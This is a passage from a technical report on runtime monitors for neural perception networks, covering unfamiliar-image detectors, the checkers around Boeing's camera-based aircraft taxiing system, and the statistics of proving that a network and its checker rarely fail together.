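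Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the values from images that the network got wrong. If a new image's values fall only in a box for correct answers, the monitor accepts the image. If they fall in boxes of both kinds, the monitor labels the image "uncertain", and in all other cases it rejects the image. Developers can tell from a large overlap between the two kinds of box that this layer doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

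Small changes in lighting can push a neuron's output just outside its range. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) found that this caused too many false alarms on a laboratory race track. His solution uses bound propagation, the technique neural network verifiers use to calculate ranges of values. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.8 for a training image, and bound propagation shows that the output stays between 0.7 and 0.95 if no pixel changes by more than Δ. The monitor then widens its box to include this range. An on/off monitor stores both "on" and "off" for a neuron that might switch.

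This also guarantees that an image within Δ of a training image in every pixel never raises an alarm. On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% of images to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. At 30 images a second, that is about two false alarms a minute instead of 11.

The new guarantee, like a proof of local robustness, covers only images almost identical to a stored one. It also limits only false alarms, not missed warnings. Some of Cheng's monitors raised no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind.

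### Scores instead of patterns

Most current detectors calculate a score for how unfamiliar an image is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score uses the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class, with a low probability taken as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. However, networks often assign high probabilities to unfamiliar images too. In the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits classified 10,000 pictures of clothes and assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit in about 4,000 cases.

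One remedy is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. In the tutorial's example, dividing by three and rejecting any input scored below 60% removed many of the clothing images and kept most of the digits.

Other detectors measure how far the neuron values are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, accounts for which values usually occur together. For example, neither a height of 1.9 metres nor a weight of 45 kilograms is unusual in an adult, but the combination is. A box monitor, which checks each value separately, would accept it.

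### Error rates in 2026

Researchers usually test a detector on two collections of images, one that the network was trained to classify and one that it wasn't. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists digits and clothes among the common pairs. The two collections in such a pair are easy to tell apart, and detectors do much worse when the unfamiliar images look like the familiar ones.

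In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an especially hard test from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that 655 of the collection's 50,000 validation images clearly belong to none of the classes. One image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small fish.

They set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 5% of the familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar images it accepted. The table shows the best of 21 detectors for each test set, all applied to EVA02-L, the most accurate of the ordinary classifiers they tested.

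| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked collection | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked by hand | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest older set | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, but a car's designers have to choose one in advance. A much larger network, with 6.7 billion weights, still accepted 64.4% of the hardest set.

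The lowest figure for that set, 51.2%, came from a model that compares images with words, using a long list of possible unfamiliar objects partly written by a language model. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave this model the true names of the unfamiliar objects, the figure fell to 6%. The model can therefore recognise most of these objects as unfamiliar, but only if someone has named them beforehand.

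*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a similar contrast for another detector of this type. When the familiar images were small photographs in ten classes, the detector accepted no handwritten digits but 37% of similar photographs from other classes. With ImageNet as the familiar set, it accepted 18% of a set of textures and 61% of NINCO. The ImageNet contrast is partly a matter of definition, because the benchmark used here sorts the ImageNet test sets into "near" and "far" by how hard they are to detect, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains.

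A false-alarm rate of 5% is far too high for a car. At 30 images a second, it produces 90 false alarms a minute, and adjusting the threshold to reduce them will let more unfamiliar images through.

These tests also don't measure how often a detector would raise an alarm when a network overlooks an obstacle altogether, which matters most on a road. A network that mistakes one fish for another has at least detected a fish, and likewise a car that mistakes an unfamiliar vehicle for a truck will still brake.

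### Limits from learning theory

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar images from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows. This must happen at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

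If familiar and unfamiliar images can come from any sources, detecting the unfamiliar ones is not learnable except in trivial cases, partly because both sources might produce the same image. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the task remains unlearnable even if the sources never overlap.

A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so a useful detector has to accept many images it has never seen. The training images don't rule out that some of these come from a source the network was not trained for. If the detector accepts only the training images to avoid accepting those, it rejects nearly everything.

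For detectors based on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that the task with non-overlapping sources is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a guarantee that relies only on finiteness may require about as many examples as there are possible images.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of an earlier paper, extends the results to a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but that detection is possible when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style.

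Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identified further conditions under which OOD detection is learnable. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the sources. Even under this definition, non-overlapping sources don't guarantee learnability. But if every unfamiliar image is more than some known distance τ from every image the familiar source can produce, a detector can accept only images within τ of a training image. It then never accepts an unfamiliar image, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones.

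These results are consistent with the benchmarks, where it is easy to tell digits from photographs but hard to tell one fish from another. They are less useful for road hazards, because a faraway truck may barely change an image of an empty foggy road, and nobody can establish a minimum distance for unforeseen hazards.

Real images are far from arbitrary, so the theorems don't show that every detector must fail in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors built on trained classifiers confuse unfamiliar inputs with inputs that are hard to classify or that produce unusual internal values. A blurred photograph of a familiar van may be hard to classify, while a strange vehicle may produce internal values similar to those of an ordinary car. They find that larger models and more data don't remove the resulting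 errors.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would still miss errors on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it detects the network's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. They call detecting these errors out-of-model-scope detection, where the model's scope is the set of inputs on which its output is correct.

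To test how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect detector using the known origin of each image. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the 18 experiments. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as blurred or brightened copies.

The share of a network's errors that a detector of unfamiliar images misses depends heavily on how common those images are. Suppose the network is wrong about 5% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. If half the images are unfamiliar, a detector that flags only the unfamiliar images, and all of them, misses about 5% of the errors. If only one in a thousand is unfamiliar, which seems more realistic for a car within its operating conditions, the detector misses 98% of them.

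The opposite mistake is to reject correct answers. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs, which lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that treated all the brightened images as unfamiliar would reject four correct answers for every wrong one. In a test with labelled images, the labels show which answers are wrong, but it isn't clear whether the brightened images should count as unfamiliar.

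Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they counted detected errors instead of detected unfamiliar images. A simple box monitor detected 75% of the errors on average, and 68% of its alarms were for images the network got wrong. Leaving misclassified training images out of the box raised the detection rate to 77% and hardly changed the share of correct alarms. More recent work also distinguishes unfamiliar images from errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), for example, describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

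The alternative is to train a second network to predict when the first will fail. The survey by Rahman and colleagues describes several such systems, including one that learns to find the parts of an image where a robot has overlooked an obstacle. Failure is the right thing to predict, but these systems need many labelled examples of it. The second network also has no proof of correctness, and it may miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training data.

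### Rules about what should happen over time

A checker can also test whether the network's successive outputs are consistent, without examining its neurons. If the network reports a truck 60 metres ahead in ten consecutive images but not in the next, the truck is probably still there. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that follows objects from image to image and treats a gap in a track as a possible missed object. It also compares the views from two cameras, because an object in one view should appear at a predictable place in the other.

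The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes PerceMon, a tool that lets engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating that a condition must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. A rule might require that an object detected with high confidence keep its class for the next half second. Such a rule could have raised an alarm in the fatal collision where the software repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian. PerceMon's performance falls rapidly as the number of objects in an image grows.

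Consistency rules can't detect an error that the network repeats in every image. If the network never detects a truck, there is no track to interrupt, and the outputs satisfy every rule until the collision. A rule that needs several images also delays detection. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second and taking ten images a second travels 9 metres while the rule waits for three images.

PerceMon's rules refer to objects that the network has already named and located. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing rules about images more directly. A pretrained network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor treats the situation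 as present if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of any reference image.

In one example, the reference images show an empty robot gripper, and the rule is that the gripper must always be empty. The distances at four successive moments are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the monitor reports a violation at that moment, which is when the gripper is holding the object.

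Kapoor and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car that had to reach a goal. With a threshold chosen to balance both kinds of error, the monitor detected 83% of the times the car was at the goal. Conformal calibration raised this to 93%, but the share of the monitor's reports that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor identified the order of the steps in four of five episodes.

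Kapoor and colleagues warn that distances between embeddings may not reflect the logical distinctions a rule needs. In the fifth episode, different steps had similar embeddings. On a road, a distant truck may block the lane but occupy only a few hundred pixels. If the encoder gives nearly the same embedding to the scene with and without the truck, no threshold will separate the two reliably. The encoder is also a deep network that nobody has proved correct.

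### What a proof about the monitor would cover

Pattern and box monitors are simple enough to verify. For a layer of 40 neurons, a single-box monitor makes at most 80 comparisons per image. Engineers could prove that it raises an alarm exactly when a neuron's value is outside its range.

A safety argument needs a different property, which is that the network's output is accurate enough for the car to act on whenever the monitor raises no alarm. No theorem derives this from the first property, and the white truck with the pattern of an empty road shows why. The monitor gets its information from the network's own neurons, so if the layer it reads no longer distinguishes the truck from the sky, the monitor can't distinguish them either.

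Cheng and colleagues' tutorial describes the closest attempt to connect the two properties, which combines a box monitor with a partial proof. A verifier takes the box as its set of inputs and tries to prove that the remaining layers never turn values in the box into an output from a list of unsafe ones. This avoids having to describe images in terms of pixels, and the monitor checks during operation that the proof applies. But the list can contain only outputs that are unsafe whatever the camera sees. "Road clear" can't be on the list because it is the right answer for many images.

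The network therefore remains in the trusted base even with the small monitor, and the safety case still needs a measured rate of errors that occur without an alarm. Retraining changes what the neurons respond to, so developers have to rebuild the monitor and measure the rate again.

These monitors are more useful for detecting that a car has left its operating conditions. Other safety arguments often assume that it stays within them. Engineers can record fog, darkness and ice in advance and measure how often the monitor misses each, but they can't do this for conditions they haven't thought of.

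## An aircraft that taxies by camera under runtime checkers

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera. Its perception network works well in some lighting conditions and badly in others. Several groups have put runtime checkers around this network or similar ones, and others have tried to prove such a network safe without a checker. With their results, we can follow one safety argument from the sensor to the brakes.

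### The network and its failures

A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. From each image, the network, called TaxiNet, estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading deviates from the direction of the line. A simple controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the rule for their version as

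φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the offset in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line. If the network reports an offset of zero instead, the aircraft keeps going straight.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran Boeing's system more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator. They started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, at different times of day and in different weather. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the aircraft started off-centre, the test gave it 10 seconds to get that close, then required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and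 left the runway in 9.1%.

When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, the aircraft passed every run it had previously failed. The network was therefore responsible for the failures. It did badly in the dim early morning and at an intersection where another runway interrupts the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

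Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82% and cut runway departures to 3.9%. Another network, trained on images spread more evenly over the conditions, left the runway in only 0.6% of runs but still couldn't handle the intersection. One departure in about 170 half-minute runs is far too many for an aircraft, even allowing for the difficult starting positions.

### Four monitors and three commands

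Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to put a checker around the network on Boeing's taxiing platform. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a checker made of four monitors, a selector and a contingency manager. Three of the monitors estimate the aircraft's offset from the centreline without using the network:

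- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's GPS velocity over time. The design prefers this estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has a larger estimated error, and it also resets the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The checker uses it only when both of those are unavailable.

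The fourth monitor tests whether the camera image resembles the network's training images. Its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

The resets matter because errors accumulate. If the measured sideways velocity is wrong by a constant 0.05 metres per second, the GPS monitor's position is wrong by 3 metres after a minute. If the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, the inertial monitor's position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

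The selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence in its own estimate, rather than taking a vote, so the checker can keep working when a sensor drops out. But a monitor that underestimates its own error may be chosen over a better one. Errors can also pass from one monitor to another. If the vision monitor mistakes another painted line for the centreline and resets the GPS position, the GPS monitor starts from the wrong place, and the inertial monitor may later pick up the same error.

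The contingency manager uses the chosen estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The network steers at normal speed while the aircraft is near the centreline. If the aircraft is further out, the manager orders it to slow down, and if it is further still, to halt. The manager also predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, and can order it to slow down or halt if that point is too far from the centreline. This prediction tests whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set.

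Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second, 10 degrees off course, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 12.5 metres to stop and moves 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it moves only about half a metre sideways. Slowing down therefore leaves much more room and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary halts. Cofer lists both avoiding unnecessary halts and staying on the runway as requirements.

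### Proofs, contracts and the assurance argument

The team synthesised the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications. In synthesis, engineers write down precisely what a program must do, and a tool derives the code and a proof that the code does it. The method suits both parts because their inputs are a few positions, speeds and error estimates, so engineers can specify them without referring to pixels.

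A correct contingency manager is no use if it receives the wrong kind of information, so the team modelled the whole design in AADL, a language for describing system architectures, and gave the components contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. A tool called AGREE checks whether the contracts are compatible.

For example, a monitor might guarantee that the true offset is within 2 metres of its estimate, as long as the sensor errors stay within stated limits. The contingency manager might guarantee a halt whenever the predicted stopping place is within 2 metres of the runway's edge. Together with a contract for the brakes, these guarantees could imply that the aircraft stays on the runway. If an engineer fitted a cheaper sensor and changed the monitor's guarantee to 3 metres, they would no longer imply this. The check would reveal the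 mismatch before anyone ran the system, but it would not show that the real sensor meets either figure.

The team used the Resolute tool to assemble the assurance argument from the architecture model. The argument rests on the Simplex design, the diversity of the monitors, the proofs for the selector and contingency manager, and a choice of actions that minimizes stopping. The team also exported the argument to AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for such arguments.

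To test the checker, the team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, first without the checker to show the unsafe behaviour, and then with the checker, which intervened to keep the aircraft safe. They trained another network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon, and the checker commanded the aircraft to slow or halt because of its predicted offset.

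These demonstrations show that the checker can handle a network that fails in unfamiliar light. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, the distance from the centreline or the rate of unnecessary halts, so we can't tell how reliably the checker does this. He also asks whether monitors and a backup can be simpler to verify than the network. Monitors that use GPS and inertial estimates clearly can be. This is less certain for the vision monitor, because it too has to find a line in an image that may contain shadows and tyre marks.

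### NASA's search for the boundary of safe behaviour

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, NASA researchers He, Schumann and Yu (2022) studied a similar centreline tracker, again with a wing camera and a flight simulator. Before the tracker is used, a tool called SYSAI finds the conditions in which it works, and a second tool, R2U2, monitors those conditions during operation.

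A simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, so a thousand runs take about 50 hours. SYSAI saves time by building a statistical model of the results so far and using it to choose the next run. It concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, where another result is most informative. The output is a surface showing the estimated distance the aircraft will stray for each starting position and heading.

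In clear conditions at 9:00, almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. Runs that started left of the line succeeded much more often than runs that started right of it. For most of their analysis, He and colleagues used a threshold of 40 feet (12.2 metres), about eight times Boeing's limit for TaxiNet. The edge of the runway that Katz and colleagues simulated is only 10 metres from the centreline, so an aircraft could meet this threshold and still leave that runway.

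With the 40-foot threshold, the tracker's success rate was satisfactory only between about 9:00 and 13:00. Earlier images were too dark, and by 15:00 the aircraft's shadow was in the picture. Fremont and colleagues found the same weakness in Boeing's network.

R2U2 turns such findings into rules in temporal logic. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) lists 28 of these rules. One is that an aircraft near the right edge must not point further right for more than 10 seconds. The delay prevents false alarms from brief errors, but an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees to the right drifts 4.4 metres in that time. The designers therefore have to set the threshold for "near the edge" at least 4.4 metres inside the edge.

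The offset and heading in this rule come from the network. If the network keeps reporting positions close to the centreline while the aircraft drifts to the right, the aircraft can leave the runway without breaking the rule. Other rules catch some bad outputs, such as numbers that freeze or jump. The Collins monitors have an advantage here because they measure the offset separately.

Several of NASA's rules don't rely on the network's output. They limit the brightness and blurriness of the image and allow the tracker to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. This window seems to end too late, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 14:00.

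Another rule deals with dirt on the lens. Analysis with SYSAI showed that a dark spot is harmless in much of the image but dangerous in places such as near the horizon or the front wheel. A conventional algorithm locates the spot, and R2U2 checks whether it covers a dangerous area. He and Schumann had two networks, one with better overall performance and one less sensitive to dirt. When dirt appears in an area critical for the first, the system switches to the second. If neither network meets the requirements, it switches to a conventional fallback.

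These studies help show where the tracker works, but neither reports how many failures the monitor caught or how often it raised false alarms. The boundary is also a statistical estimate from simulated runs, so the tracker could fail in a small region between the conditions that SYSAI tested.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

Katz and colleagues tried to prove that the taxiing network, without a runtime checker, never lets the aircraft leave the runway and always moves it towards the runway's centre. The proof covers every image that a trained generator can produce, as in the competition benchmark that generates images of a car ahead.

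They collected 10,000 images along a 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as which part of a centreline dash is visible. The combined network therefore has four inputs.

The proof divides all offsets up to 11 metres and headings up to 30 degrees into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier calculates the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated image could cause. The equations of motion then give all the cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step gives every cell the aircraft can ever reach, and possibly some it can't.

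Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers every sequence of generated images, which no number of test runs could do.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, made the calculation more precise by following two control steps at a time. In their tests, the original method showed only that the aircraft ends up within a group of 661 cells, and the new one narrowed the group to 240. They state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

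There are two reasons for this caution. The generator produced flawed images near the limits of its two extra inputs, so Katz and colleagues left out those values, which made up 36% of the range. They also measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. Most were close, but few if any were identical, and the proof does not cover a real image that differs slightly from every generated one. They suggest adding small pixel changes to the verification, which would cover images near the generated ones.

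A bigger gap is that the proof doesn't cover other times of day or weather conditions, which were left to future work. It therefore excludes the afternoon shadow that caused errors in the other taxiing networks. The verified network is also much smaller than Boeing's, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) reported a better generator. Its extra inputs stand for physical quantities, such as lighting, so a proof over a range of inputs covers a stated range of conditions. On taxiing images not used in training, its typical pixel error was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the generator in the original proof. The researchers did not repeat the taxiing proof with it. They used their new verification method on a simulated car that brakes for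 an obstacle. The method settled all 10,000 cells of a problem on which Cai and colleagues had left 38% open. The images still came from a simulator, and no proof relates the generator's images to those from a real camera.

The taxiing network is still a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. The task is to check whether the combined network's output stays close to that of a simpler, linear model. This check covers one output at a time, not the aircraft's whole path.

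### Replacing the network with its error rates

Another approach replaces both the camera and the network with a table of measured errors, which works for a network of any size. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built such a table for Boeing's network from 11,108 labelled images. They sorted headings into three classes and counted how often the network confused one class with another. When the aircraft was pointing along the runway, for example, the network chose the right class 67.5% of the time. A program called a probabilistic model checker can combine these figures with the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

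The system also has a runtime guard, which accepts an image only if it satisfies rules extracted from the network. About 82% of the images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. If each image failed independently with a probability of 17.9%, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.6%. Such runs are probably more common than this, because a shadow that makes one image fail will usually still be there in the next.

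The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much this matters by separating bright images from dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the risk that an aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps each, given at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointed along it.

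| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues also proved a bound for light that changes unpredictably. If the probability of failure in each period is at most ε, and each period ends with the aircraft in a state where that limit holds for the next, the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For example, a limit of 1% per period gives a limit of 9.6% over ten periods.

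### What was proved, tested and assumed

The table compares the support for each argument.

| Work | Proved | Tested or measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofer | The selector and contingency manager meet their specifications, and the contracts fit together | The checker intervenes when the network is badly trained | The monitors' error estimates are right, and the brakes work as expected |
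| He and Schumann | No safety property | Where the tracker succeeds in simulation | The network's outputs are good enough for the rules that use them |
| Katz and colleagues | The aircraft stays on the runway for all generated images, from most starting states | How close the generated images are to the training images | The generator covers what the camera will record |
| Watson and colleagues | Limits on the failure probability, given the error rates | The network's error rates in bright and dark images | The images are representative, and errors at successive steps are independent |

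In every case, the proofs start from numbers or generated images that represent the outside world. The Collins design has the most convincing starting point, because engineers can measure a GPS receiver's error without knowing anything about the network. Its proofs also still hold after the network is retrained, whereas Katz and colleagues would have to verify the new network. However, Katz and colleagues prove that the network steers well, while the Collins checker would be just as safe if it halted the aircraft every few metres.

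### Why taxiing is an easy case

The Collins checker doesn't need the network because it only has to locate the aircraft on a mapped runway, which GPS and a runway database can do in any light. The demonstration protects against leaving the runway. A checker that also had to prevent collisions would need another way to detect obstacles, since GPS and the database can't detect, for example, a fuel truck parked on the centreline.

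The checker can also be less accurate than the network. If the edge is 10 metres from the centreline, a position error of 3 metres still leaves room to halt in time, although it would be too large for keeping the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line.

The fallback is also easy. A taxiing aircraft that stops is usually safe, so the contingency manager can order a halt whenever there is doubt. The main exception is an active runway, where another aircraft may be about to land.

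Cofer lists harder problems for later work: keeping clear of other aircraft in flight, deciding whether to land or go around, and deciding whether to abandon a take-off. An aircraft can't halt in flight, and it can halt on the runway only early in a take-off. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 4 metres to stop from a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, but more than 800 metres from 70 metres per second. A false alarm late in the take-off could therefore make the aircraft run off the end of the runway.

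## How often the network and the checker fail together

With a runtime checker in place, a hazard normally causes harm only if the network and the checker both fail. Engineers need to know how often that happens, but it should be too rare to observe easily. They can either test the whole vehicle for a very long time or test the parts and calculate the rate from the results.

### How long a test has to be

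A failure-free test gives 95% confidence that a system fails less than λ times an hour if a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing. The test must therefore last for n hours, where

n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, this gives the three billion hours mentioned earlier. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

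Fixing bugs during the test doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Road deaths are more common than this, so measuring their rate by test driving is less impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would be enough.

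These figures assume a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. By the same method, a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference in deaths was statistically significant.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

In 2016, 275 million miles seemed out of reach for a test fleet, but the robotaxi company Waymo has now driven almost that far. According to its own analysis, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo describes this as an 82% reduction (quoted in Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

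Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance could easily shift a count of 185 by 14% either way, but it can't explain a gap this large. The human figure is less certain because it depends on which drivers, roads and crashes Waymo chose for the comparison, and Loupia advises caution about the method. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

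This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would not quite show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher.

An average can also hide a weakness in an uncommon situation. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene.

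Software changes weaken the evidence further. Suppose 20 successive versions of the software had each driven an equal share of the 271 million miles. Each version would have driven about 13.6 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 51 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about nine. That difference is enough to show that each version has fewer injury crashes. But human drivers would cause only 0.15 deaths in that distance, so a version's own miles would provide almost no evidence about its death rate. Engineers can reasonably carry some evidence over to the next version when the change is small, but this is harder to justify for a retrained network, because retraining can alter its response to any image.

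The record also covers the car as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the perception network missed something and another part of the car prevented a crash.

### Multiplying two measurements

Calculating the risk from the parts looks much cheaper. If every dangerous failure requires an error by the network that the checker misses, then

system failure rate = network failure rate × share of those failures that the checker misses

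Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10^-5 an hour. If the checker misses one in a thousand of these errors, the system fails once in 100 million hours (10^-8 an hour). If the checker misses one in ten, the system fails once in a million hours (10^-6 an hour), which is a hundred times as often.

It takes about 300,000 hours of testing to show that the network's error rate is below 10^-5 per hour. The checker must catch about 3,000 errors without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. Testing the combined system to show a failure rate below 10^-8 per hour would take 300 million hours.

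However, the 3,000 errors have to be ones the network makes on the road. At a rate of 10^-5 an hour, that many errors take 300 million hours to occur, so there is no saving.

Engineers can collect network errors faster by causing them. Bansal and colleagues deleted the obstacle from the network's output to test their LiDAR checker, and Cofer's team deliberately trained networks badly. But a real network may miss most of its obstacles in fog, and deleting an obstacle on a clear day doesn't test the checker in fog.

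The table uses invented figures to show how much this can matter, assuming that obstacles are equally common in both kinds of weather.

| | Clear air | Fog | All driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Network errors per hour | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| Obstacles the checker misses | 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Both fail, per hour | 10^-10 | 9 × 10^-5 | 9 × 10^-7 |

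Multiplying the two averages in the last column gives a system failure rate of 1.1 × 10^-8 an hour. The true rate is about 80 times higher, because the checker misses 8% of the obstacles that the network misses, compared with 0.1% of all obstacles. The two fail independently within each kind of weather, but most of the network's errors occur in fog, where the checker also misses more.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller. If two parts fail with probabilities p_A and p_B, the probability that both fail is

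p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The second term is the covariance between how hard each situation is for the network and how hard it is for the checker. It is positive when situations that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and it accounts for nearly all the risk in the example.

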